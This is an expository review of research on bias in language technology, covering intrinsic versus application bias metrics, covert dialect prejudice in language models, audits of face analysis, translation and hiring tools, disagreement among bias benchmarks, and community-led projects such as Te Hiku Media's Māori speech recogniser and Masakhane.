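Projection methods are based on the assumption that removing bias from a model's representations will reduce bias in the applications that use them. This assumption seemed to be untested, so Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word embeddings and measured their internal bias with WEAT, which tests, for example, whether female words are closer to family words and male words to career words. They then used the embeddings in systems for hate speech detection and coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to), and measured how unequally those systems treated different groups.

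To see whether the two kinds of bias moved together, they made the embeddings less biased, then more biased, and remeasured both kinds each time. They repeated this with two embedding methods, in English and Spanish, for hundreds of trained models. The two measures had a moderately high correlation in a handful of conditions, but in most they had no correlation or a negative one. A team could therefore improve its WEAT score without making its application fairer, or even while making it less fair.

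Later work has qualified this result. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a case in which internal bias had predicted application bias well, and found that the researchers had measured both on the same dataset. When internal bias was measured on a different dataset, the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). A 2024 reanalysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, revisited the original experiments, using the same words in the internal and application tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for coreference but remained weak or absent for hate speech. Even an embedding with a perfect WEAT score of 0 produced a coreference system with an F1 gap of about 0.1 (out of 1).

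Internal measures of bias can therefore predict an application's behaviour only if they test for the same bias in the same words as the application, and sometimes not even then. Most people who debias a general-purpose model don't know which applications it will be used in, so they can't match the words in advance.

The best recent test, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), covers eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. It uses Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. Given only a surname, each model had to divide 100 points among levels of university prestige and types of secondary school. Seven of the eight gave clearly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones, by margins from 7 points (Llama 4 Maverick) to 62 (Gemini 3.6 Flash).

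The same models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant appeared with the same evidence under both an elite surname and a common one. The difference in scores was practically zero for five models, including Gemini, and the other three showed at most a slight advantage for elite names. The strength of a model's association did not reliably predict its effect on decisions (r = 0.201). With only eight models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

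This is good news about some current models, but the applicants came with four clear pieces of evidence, which left little room for a stereotype to decide the outcome. Abdullah X also cites earlier studies in which changing only an applicant's name did alter the hiring and salary advice that language models gave. The practical recommendation from 2020, to test the application itself, still seems to hold up, because an internal score, good or bad, doesn't prove whether decisions will be fair.

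A model's written reasoning is not a dependable substitute either. In most of the comparisons by Rajwal and colleagues, the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6.

### Covert prejudice against dialects

Training on human feedback is probably the most widely used repair, since most chatbots go through it, and it clearly changes what models write when someone asks about race. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) asked whether it also changes how models judge people who never mention their race. They gave 12 models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" in African American English and "I am so happy when I wake up" in mainstream English. They then measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with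 words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". Because the tweets in each pair differ only in dialect, any difference in the descriptions must be caused by dialect.

Researchers compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They used ratings of adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rating of the top five adjectives rose from −0.22 to 1.05. When the prompt hinted at race only through African American English, the average rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4's top adjectives for African Americans included "brilliant" and "intelligent", while those for writers of African American English included "suspicious" and "ignorant". Larger models also had less overt prejudice than smaller ones but more covert prejudice.

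In hypothetical trials where a short text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used AAE and 62.1% of those who used mainstream English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of AAE users and 22.8% of mainstream English users. No court decides cases this way, and a model with no relevant evidence has little except the dialect to go on. These results, like the surname experiment, suggest that the harm would be greatest where a system judges people from very little information.

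GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than human feedback, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) controlled for this better by training copies of one model, Llama 3 8B, with three methods for learning from people's preferences. Overt bias shifted, but the pattern of covert bias barely changed. The result was the same with a second model, Mistral, with other sets of preferences, and with three rounds of training instead of one. Translating the preference data into AAE didn't change the overall pattern either, although the translations came from GPT-3.5 and may have been poor. Training the model on ordinary instructions first, a standard step in building a chatbot, made the biases harder to shift.

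The covert prejudice is still easy to find in models that anyone can download. Abdullah and Orji tested ten of them on adjectives that might matter to a landlord, a neighbour or a roommate. All ten associated AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than mainstream American English, and the associations were generally worst for Nigerian Pidgin. The models preferred standard Nigerian English to mainstream American English for tenants, but not for neighbours or roommates. The stereotypes differed by dialect, so a repair designed for AAE might do little for Nigerian Pidgin. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

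Hofmann and colleagues' finding about covert prejudice therefore holds for newer open models. It is harder to say whether it holds for the best closed models, because the method requires the probabilities that a model assigns to words, and OpenAI's restrictions already limited what the researchers could measure in GPT-4.

The finding that overt prejudice has mostly gone is less secure. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate tweets for 12 traits. All three rated AAE tweets worse, and the gap was generally larger when they were given both versions of a tweet together, as a system that ranks applicants might be. Labelling the dialects in the prompt widened the gap further for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. This doesn't directly contradict Hofmann and colleagues,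 whose prompts named a racial group rather than a dialect. A model may have learned to be careful about "Black people" but not about "African American English".

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to fix this specific problem by training Llama to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the mainstream version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for about half of the traits, though the paper is inconsistent about which ones. When it compared two tweets side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Telling the model to be fair worked better in some tests, but the results varied with the wording of the instruction and from one run to the next.

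One likely reason is that the models were trained on so little text in the dialect. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), text in African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because the filters that clean these collections remove a disproportionate amount of it. Removing bias from a finished model therefore requires counteracting both this shortage and the reward models' preference for mainstream English.

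### When equal treatment is the mistake

Training a model to give two dialects identical scores makes sense if the question is whether the writer is lazy. For some other questions, the right answer depends on the group. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of compulsory military service in the United States, which applies to men but not women. A model that gives the same answer for both is factually wrong. Another of their examples depends on values. Calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, because the first insult repeats a stereotype about the person's group.

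One benchmark uses 16,000 questions in eight scenarios to test whether models recognise when differences between groups matter. Across ten models, this ability was distinct from what other fairness tests measure, and existing debiasing methods could make it worse. A likely reason is that many of these methods reward a model for ignoring groups. Answers to questions of fact can be checked, but for questions of value somebody has to decide which differences matter, and people will disagree.

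An abuse filter will misjudge some uses of reclaimed slurs if it treats members of the group and outsiders identically. A standard repair, swapping the names of groups in the training data, would train the filter to ignore this difference.

### Better repairs or an earlier start?

This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls a model "debiased" without saying which behaviour changed, but giving up on repairs would be a mistake. People already depend on these models, and a better design in three years won't help someone whose job application a model screens tomorrow. The most convincing repairs had a narrow aim, and researchers judged them by the behaviour they were meant to change, as Rajwal and colleagues did with answers to BBQ. A developer who wants a fairer filter should therefore measure its mistakes for each group before and after the repair, and check that the gap closed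 because the filter made fewer mistakes about the worst-off group.

Intervening before a model is finished helps only if it changes something that a later repair can't. Zhao and colleagues intervened earlier, but most of the bias remained because they used the same narrow definition of it. The case for early intervention is much stronger when the finished model lacks something it needs. Further training can't easily make up for the AAE that never reached the model, and adjusting a filter's weights can't give it information about who wrote a post. Fixing that would require changing the filter's inputs or its purpose.

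## When does finding bias lead to a better system?

The best argument for detection is that companies have sometimes improved or withdrawn a biased product after somebody measured the bias. This is most likely when the measurement identifies a specific failure in a specific product and the company knows how to fix it. Many published bias measures aren't that specific, and even tests that detect bias reliably can give conflicting results about which of two systems is more biased.

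### Face analysis before and after an audit

The best-documented success comes from computer vision. In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered software that classified faces in photographs as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested all three products on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. Existing test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned people (86% in one of them), so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled this one to have roughly equal numbers of lighter and darker faces.

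The three products had overall error rates of 6.3% to 12.1%, which a company might have considered good enough to advertise. But *Gender Shades* also breaks the errors down by gender and skin type together. The products misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to the companies in December 2017, with the company names left out, and published the names the following February. *The New York Times* covered the results. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Face++ followed after about six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the share of faces that each product misclassified.

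| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

In 2018, Amazon and Kairos scored much as the other three companies had in 2017. This isn't quite a controlled experiment, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017, and the other companies may have been planning new versions anyway. But the largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, and both IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their updates. The audit very probably made the companies act sooner.

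The improvement was narrower than it might look from the table. The original paper gave enough detail for a company to rebuild the test set and tune its software to official portraits of politicians. Face software also does more than classify gender. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

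Companies' reports of their own fixes also need checking. IBM repeated the audit on the new version of its software and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, whereas Buolamwini and Raji measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%.

The audit also gave people evidence against selling face recognition at all. Civil rights groups and members of Congress cited it, and several American cities restricted or banned the technology. During the racial equality protests in June 2020, IBM left the market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until a federal law regulated the technology. The protests were probably the immediate cause, but the evidence of bias was already available. Finding bias can help persuade a company to withdraw a product as well as repair it.

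### Gender in machine translation

Turkish uses the same pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", so "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". Translation programs used to pick one, and they tended to make doctors male and nurses female. In 2018, Google Translate began to show both feminine and masculine translations of some gender-neutral words and phrases.

The first version had to recognise that a phrase was ambiguous, translate it once for each gender, and check that the two translations differed only in gender. In 2020, Google introduced a simpler method for some languages, which translates the phrase once and then uses a second model to rewrite the result with the other gender. In both versions, the user chooses the gender, which the program used to guess. The underlying model can stay as biased as before, but the bias does less harm because the user sees both options.

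*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) tested for a different fault. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the word "her" shows that the doctor is a woman. A Spanish translation should therefore call her "la doctora", but a biased program writes the masculine "el doctor". Showing both versions is a poor remedy here because only one is correct, and a user who doesn't know Spanish may not be able to tell which.

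They ran 3,888 English sentences of this kind through four commercial programs, in up to eight languages each. Other software then matched each person in the English sentence to the corresponding word in the translation and identified its grammatical gender. Native speakers checked a sample and agreed with the software 87% of the time. Google Translate gave the right gender in 53.1% of the Spanish translations and 39.6% of the Italian ones. The best result was 74.1%, for Microsoft's German translations. All four programs were more accurate when the sentence fitted a stereotype.

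Another experiment showed how little the programs relied on the pronoun. Stanovsky and colleagues added "pretty" before each woman's job and "handsome" before each man's. The extra word should make no difference to anyone who has understood the sentence, but Google's accuracy rose by 10.4 percentage points in Spanish and 11.2 in Russian, apparently because the stereotype attached to the adjective counteracted the one attached to the job.

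This study can't have prompted Google's change, which came first. Smaller studies had already described the problem, and any user could easily see it, so it is hard to say how much credit researchers deserve. The translation case is therefore weaker evidence than the face analysis case that finding bias leads to a better system.

The 2019 scores are also too old to describe current translation systems, many of which use large language models. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading language models a test based on WinoBias, one of the two collections of sentences that Stanovsky and colleagues used. The models had to decide whom a pronoun referred to. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means always following the stereotype, they averaged 0.27. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0 and Mistral Large scored 0.83. A translator has to make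 the same decision about "her", so some of these models probably still turn women doctors into men. But the test didn't involve translation, and the models may behave differently when they translate.

### Amazon's hiring tool

In 2014, Amazon started building a program to rank job applicants by their résumés. It trained the program on ten years of its own hiring data, and the program learned to rank men higher. The program ranked résumés lower if they contained the word "women's" or the names of certain women's colleges, as Buolamwini (2019) told a committee of the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*.

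Amazon first made the program neutral towards those terms. This repair was too narrow, like the one that left most of the gender information in Bolukbasi and colleagues' word embeddings. The program also favoured words such as "executed", which male engineers used more often, and nobody could list every such word in advance. Amazon eventually disbanded the team and kept a much weaker version of the program for chores such as removing duplicate applications.

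The public learned about Amazon's hiring tool only in October 2018, when Reuters reported that the company had abandoned it, so outside pressure can't explain the decision. Bias also wasn't the only problem. Reuters reported that the program often recommended unqualified people, which gave Amazon another reason to drop it.

*Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom* (Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to show what is lost when a company keeps such results private. Applicants who knew about the bias could have withdrawn or not applied, and regulators could have investigated. Other companies building similar tools could have learned from the failure several years earlier.

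### What the cases have in common

In all three cases, somebody connected a concrete failure to one product whose owner could change it. An engineer at Microsoft who read that the company's software misclassified a fifth of darker-skinned women knew which product to fix and how to tell whether the fix had worked. Publicity probably helped with face analysis, particularly because the audit named three competitors at once and none would have wanted to be the last to improve. Publicity may also have helped with translation, but it played no part at Amazon.

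These conditions don't guarantee a good outcome. Sap and colleagues also named a product, Perspective, whose owner could change it, and gave examples anyone could test. Yet the filters replacing Perspective have much the same fault.

One difference is that the face analysis companies had an easier problem to fix. The correct answers were mostly uncontroversial, and the companies' statements suggest that they fixed much of the problem by training on more varied photographs. This also reduced the total number of errors, which made the product better for customers in general. A filter's owner has a harder choice, because a more lenient filter lets more abuse through. The face analysis audit succeeded partly because the fix was already in the companies' interest, as we would expect from Field and colleagues' argument about interest convergence.

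Even a simple repair can create new problems, though. IBM was sued over its use of Flickr photographs, which was partly a response to this audit. Companies also don't always welcome the findings. Buolamwini told Congress about "corporate hostility" towards research that showed bias in an existing product.

Three well-known cases can't show how often finding bias leads to a better system, because people remember the audits that changed something and there is no good count of the ones companies ignored. In a 2024 review quoted by Delobelle and colleagues, Birhane and colleagues concluded that audits of AI systems "do not consistently translate into more concrete objectives to regulate system outcomes".

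### Results that someone can act on

Some bias measures are harder to act on than others, whoever receives the result. Delobelle and colleagues define a measure's actionability as the degree to which its results enable informed action. That action might be retraining a model, adding a safeguard, delaying a release or abandoning the product, depending on who is acting. A developer can retrain a model and a regulator can fine its owner, but a user can usually only stop using it.

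They suggest that anyone who proposes a bias measure should explain:

- why the measure is needed, for instance because no existing one covers a particular language
- what the researchers mean by bias, including who is harmed and how
- what range of values the score can take, and which value would be ideal
- what kinds of model and situation the measure is meant for
- how reliable it is, meaning whether similar tests give similar results and how large the margin of error is

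Developers can easily act on the separate error rates that Sap and colleagues reported for harmless tweets in African American English and white-aligned English. They can see whom the filter is failing and by how much, and they know that both rates should be low and roughly equal. A score of 0.6 on a word-association test gives them almost no guidance, because they can't tell from it whether the problem is serious or trivial, or which part of the product to change.

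To see how often researchers provide this information, Delobelle and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology and a few other sources, screened 1,181 papers, and read the 146 that proposed a new bias measure.

| What Delobelle and colleagues looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| A reason for the measure | No clear reason in 20% of papers |
| A definition of the bias | Impossible to work out in 25% |
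| A definition kept separate from the method of measuring it | The two confused in 24% |
| The range of possible scores | Given in 82% |
| The ideal score | Given in 77%, but discussed in only about a third of those |
| The intended use | Missing in 47% |

The reliability results are less clear. They write that 28 papers discussed any aspect of reliability, but the numbers in their table add up to 59, which is still only 40% of the papers. Nineteen teams justified a new measure by saying that existing ones were unreliable, but only eight of those teams examined the reliability of their own.

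Another common problem was that the test didn't match the stated purpose. Li and colleagues (2022), for example, introduced their measure by describing a recruiting program that marks down women's résumés. But the measure detects stereotypes in how a model represents groups, so it wouldn't show an employer whether women were losing jobs. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño (2022) wrote about racism, sexism and ageism, but used two tests of whether a model associates pleasantness more with flowers than with insects, and more with musical instruments than with weapons.

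This review supports the complaint that much detection research stops too early. Still, a measure can be useful even if its intended use isn't explained. Somebody who builds a test of gender bias in Spanish translation may think the use too obvious to mention. Delobelle and colleagues also took their requirements from earlier research and didn't check whether papers that met them led to more repairs. That would be worth testing, since more repairs are the main reason to care about actionability.

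### What people inside companies need

Interviews with people who do this work suggest that several of the requirements matter in practice. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who evaluate language models for demeaning or stereotyped portrayals of groups. Most worked at large technology companies or AI start-ups. They knew about public tests such as StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but no more than two of them used the same test or tool.

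All 12 people had rejected public measures of bias because they didn't fit the product. A team building a workplace assistant, for instance, needs to know how it handles situations at work, which a general list of racial stereotypes may not cover. Many also doubted that the tests measured what they were supposed to. One person found that many examples in a dataset meant for finding gender bias in hate speech filters merely contained words about gender. Half were uncomfortable with public datasets because the answers might have been in a model's training data.

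The interviewees also wanted to know what a score meant. One described ending up with a number and having to decide "when will this number become problematic?" Another said their organisation preferred a short list of tests that a product must pass before release, "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything". An earlier paper on the same interviews, *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), reports that four of the 12 saw a need for specific quality assurances and thought ordinary software testing might be a better way to get them.

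Some interviewees gave low priority to measuring a harm if they had no idea how to reduce it. This is understandable when time is short, but it means a company may never find out how common a harm is because nobody there knows what to do about it. Outside researchers can help by documenting problems that have no solution yet.

Better measures would remove only some of these obstacles. Several interviewees couldn't use public tools because of licensing or customer-data rules, and others had no time to look for them. Some saw little commercial reason to measure demeaning portrayals, compared with faults that make a product work badly. One, who speaks a European language with little digital text, had considered building a test for that language but decided too few people would use the test.

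Harvey and colleagues recommend that researchers define a harm before they build a test for it, publish typical scores for users to compare theirs with, and make tests easy to adapt. The advice is sensible, but it comes from a small and unusual group of interviewees. The researchers emailed 73 strangers and interviewed one of them. They found the rest through contacts, social media and referrals, and people who had struggled with public measures were probably more willing to talk. The study describes these problems but, as Harvey and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't show how common they are.

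### Why a test can detect bias but not rank models

Companies and public bodies increasingly want to know which of several models is the least biased. That is harder to determine than whether a model is biased at all. Suppose a test offers a choice between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped answer, so that an unbiased model would choose each half the time. If one model chooses the stereotype 60% of the time, a tester needs about 200 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the bias. If a second model chooses it 61% of the time, the tester would need to ask each model about 37,500 questions to have the same chance of detecting the difference between them.

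Guey and colleagues tested both abilities in September 2026. They rebuilt ten published or custom-made tests of gender bias about occupations and ran them on ten leading models from the United States, China and Europe. Eight of the tests clearly detected bias. The other two, BBQ and BiasAsker, use such direct questions about stereotypes that most of the models nearly always gave a neutral answer. This is progress, but it also means that the BBQ scores companies publish may no longer distinguish one good model from another, at least on gender.

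The eight tests that detected bias did not agree on which models were worst. Guey and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every test puts the models in the same order. Eight random orders would give about 0.12 on average, and these tests gave 0.07 (p = 0.83). The comparison covers nine models because Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer one of the tests. With so few models, the study could have detected only agreement above about 0.23, so the tests may still agree weakly.

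The likely explanations are that the tests are too imprecise to separate very similar models, or that they measure different things. To find out which, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models, which should have been easier to tell apart from the others. Some tests did become more consistent. In one, Marked Personas, the agreement between two halves of the questions rose from 0.39 to 0.71. But different tests still ranked the models no more similarly than expected by chance (W = 0.13 for six tests on all 16 models).

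Imprecision is therefore only part of the explanation, and the scores for individual models suggest another part. In the table, a positive score means that a model favoured men or followed the stereotype, and a negative score means that it favoured women.

| Model | Describing an imaginary person (Marked Personas) | Working out whom a pronoun refers to (WinoBias) | Choosing between two equal job candidates |
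|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.65 | 0.00 | refused |

A publisher who wants help writing stories would prefer GPT-5.2, which followed stereotypes least of the ten models when it described people. An employer who wants help choosing staff might prefer Mistral Large, which followed stereotypes most in its descriptions but favoured neither sex when choosing job candidates. Both choices are reasonable because the models apparently behave differently when they write freely and when they have to choose between people, perhaps because developers have trained them to be careful about obvious discrimination.

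The pattern was even stronger for social class. When choosing between equally good candidates from elite and working-class backgrounds, the models picked the working-class one in 273 of 278 decisions, though their free descriptions of people leaned slightly towards stereotypes. The rankings from different tests also did not agree for class. They agreed somewhat for age (W = 0.32), but this agreement was no longer statistically significant when Guey and colleagues left out tests on which the models barely differed.

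Some caution is needed because Guey and colleagues wrote their own versions of all ten tests, and each had only 12 to 40 questions about gender. The job candidate test had 12, so the difference between GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large might change in a longer test. They estimate that ranking models this similar would take about 38 questions on that test, 250 on Marked Personas and 1,000 on BiasLab, a test they designed. Longer tests would make each ranking more stable, but if the tests measure different things, more questions would only make the disagreement between them clearer.

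Most of these tests also measure how fairly a model treats the people it describes or judges, so a good score doesn't show that it treats its users fairly. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, point out that a model could treat every job applicant fairly and still give some users worse advice. For example, it might suggest firmer tactics for negotiating a salary to one user than to another because of their names or the way they write. In a case study with Chilean names, they found that three models' answers varied systematically with the user's name, most consistently on questions about employment.

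An employer comparing two hiring tools should run both on applications like the ones it receives, and decide beforehand which mistakes matter most. A website choosing between filters should do the same with its own users' posts, to learn how often each filter removes harmless ones. If a large test of this kind finds no clear difference between the two products, the buyer can reasonably choose on price or other grounds.

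A ranking can also leave out the best behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every question about equal job candidates because it had only their names to judge by. That was arguably the right response, but it produced no score, so Guey and colleagues had to drop the model from the comparison. They suggest that future audits report refusals separately, since counting them as perfect fairness would reward a model for never answering.

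## What happens when fairness is designed in from the start?

A few language systems were designed from the start for people whom general systems serve badly, and some work well. In the strongest example, a Māori radio station built its own speech recognition and kept control of the recordings used to train it. Other projects with similar aims have produced translations too poor to use, or have taken people's data without asking. Starting early gives a team choices it wouldn't have later, but the team can still choose badly.

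Designers have two established methods for this kind of work. Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers worked with trade unions so that employees could help shape the computer systems they would have to use. In value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others developed in the United States from the 1990s, designers work out whose values a system affects, find out what those people want, and choose technical features to match. The people affected include some who never use the system, such as someone whose voice is in the training data. The methods overlap, but participatory design requires a company to share some decisions, while value sensitive design allows it to make them all itself.

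### Speech recognition for Māori

Te Hiku Media is a radio station in the far north of New Zealand. It belongs to five iwi (Māori tribes), according to RNZ, the country's public broadcaster, and its main purpose is to keep te reo Māori, the Māori language, in use. *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, an article by NVIDIA, whose chips the station uses, traces the project to 2013, when tribal elders agreed that the station should put its archive online. The big video platforms required users to sign over some rights to whatever they uploaded, so the station built its own platform. It then needed transcripts of about 1,000 hours of native speakers, some born in the late nineteenth century. Typing these out took too long, and in 2016 the staff began working on automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text.

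The developers of a speech recogniser for te reo Māori made two decisions before training a model. They promised to use people's recordings only for the benefit of Māori, and wrote this into a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. They also decided whose speech mattered most. They recorded elders first, because the archive was full of people who spoke like them, and then ran a public campaign to reach learners and younger speakers. More than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and recorded over 300 hours of phrases. Mahelona and Jones (2020), in *Indigenous ASR*, say this was enough to build the first speech recogniser for the language.

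In value sensitive design terms, the elders' wish to keep control was the value, and the platform and licence were the features that protected it. But the elders were more than consultants, since their tribes own the station. In *Language Technologies as if People Mattered*, Markl, Hall-Lew and Lai (2024) think developers should likewise go well beyond participatory design and give communities sovereignty over their data, and perhaps over the technology too. They report that Te Hiku turned down requests from outside developers to buy or license its recordings. One employee recalled how schools had beaten the language out of earlier generations, and said that "now they want to sell our language back to us as a service".

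*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, by Leoni, Steven and colleagues at Te Hiku (2024), reports that the software's word error rate fell from 27% to 10% as they changed the type of model and expanded the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, so a 1,000-word broadcast would now have about 100 mistakes. The software works less well when people mix te reo Māori with English, as many bilingual people do. NVIDIA gives its accuracy as 92% for te reo Māori and 82% for mixed speech. All of these figures come from the station or its supplier.

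The clearest sign that the early decisions mattered is a model that Te Hiku refused to release. It mostly fixed a fault in the previous version, which lost text when a second person started speaking, and it had a lower word error rate. But native speakers in the Far North often pronounce "wh" as "h", although the spelling doesn't change. Earlier versions had spelled these words correctly, while the new one sometimes wrote "whakamua" (forward) as "haka mua", which is gibberish.

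Language specialists noticed this when they read the transcripts, and the station decided it couldn't release a model that failed the tribes the station belonged to. It was willing to tolerate another new fault, confusion between "ko" and "kua", because either word could be grammatical in those sentences. The engineers suspected that the model had learned to write every "h" sound as "h" from 930 hours of added English recordings. They added about 90 hours of regionally varied Māori speech and more than 500 hours of artificial recordings that switch between languages, which largely fixed the "h" problem and lowered the error rate further.

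A company that looked only at the average would have released the worse model. Te Hiku's team included people who could hear the difference and had the authority to stop the release. That matters more than when the project started.

The work was expensive, though. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* describes the main government grant, worth about US$8 million, which followed several smaller ones. RNZ says it runs for seven years from 2020. The grant has to pay for more than one speech recogniser, because the project, Papa Reo, also aims to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Still, few communities of this size could raise as much, and a government can withdraw its funding.

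A community can also control only the recordings it holds. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser for many languages. Chandran (2023) reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that it was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), staff at Te Hiku called it ground-breaking that one model could transcribe so many languages. But they also asked where OpenAI had got the Indigenous recordings and "who gave them access to it", in a passage Willison (2023) quoted in a post on the article. The station's licence couldn't prevent OpenAI from training Whisper on te reo Māori, because Whisper probably used other recordings.

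### Translation for African languages

Masakhane, whose name roughly means "we build together" in isiZulu, is a network of researchers and volunteers working on African languages. It began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning conference. *Masakhane* (2020) states that the network aimed to build a community of African researchers, produce data and tools, and find ways of working that other regions could copy.

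Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, describe how the Masakhane network worked in its first year. They place participation on a scale from crowdsourcing, where people only supply data, up to projects where people also help define the problem and interpret the results. Masakhane aimed for the top of the scale. Anyone could join without qualifications, members voted on meeting agendas, and 33 of them chose which languages to work on. More than 400 people from at least 20 countries took part. They used free computing from Google and the network's own tutorials to train translation models for about 40 African languages, many of which had almost no digital text.

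Most of the training text came from a collection of religious texts called JW300, because little else existed in so many languages. The models scored reasonably well on held-out sentences from the same collection. Eleven volunteers then corrected the models' translations of other texts, including a 39-item survey about COVID-19. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

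| Language | Training examples | Score on the standard test | Score on the COVID-19 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 |
| Hausa | 333,845 | 41.1 | 27.0 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 31.3 |

The survey compared each of the model's translations with a volunteer's corrected version of it, which normally makes scores higher. A score of 0.3 therefore means that the volunteer had to rewrite nearly everything. Yoruba is the exception, since its volunteer changed very little. The exact figures are unreliable because most languages had only one volunteer, and when two people corrected the same Hausa translations, their results agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.56). Igbo did worse than Yoruba with almost the same amount of training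 data. Nekoto and colleagues think this is because Igbo has many dialects, which the training text mixed, while the volunteer had to choose one.

The Dendi model was unusable even though Dendi speakers took part in the project, but they recognized the failure, which a team without them could easily have missed. For many of these languages, people had never checked machine translations before. Proactive projects need to detect problems as much as any others do, and Masakhane's members could do so because they spoke the languages.

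The network has lasted, and by 2025 it had published 359 models and 25 datasets on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025). Other researchers now routinely use its datasets, including one for recognising names of people and places in 20 African languages. But most of the training sets in its collection for labelling parts of speech contain fewer than 1,000 sentences, according to *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026). The early work relied mainly on volunteers' time and computing donated by Google rather than money, so the network depended on a company that sells its own translation products.

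### Recordings of African American English

Speech recognition also works badly for many speakers of African American English (AAE). In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' software and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, worked with Google to collect better data. Their project, Elevate Black Voices, recorded about 600 hours of AAE from people in 32 states and released the collection in 2025.

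Before releasing the recordings, the partners agreed that Howard would own them. Howard decides who else may use them, starting with other historically Black colleges and universities, and Google can use them to improve its products. Recording in a range of states also matters because AAE varies by region, age and gender, and a recogniser trained on recordings from one city could still be as bad as before for everyone else.

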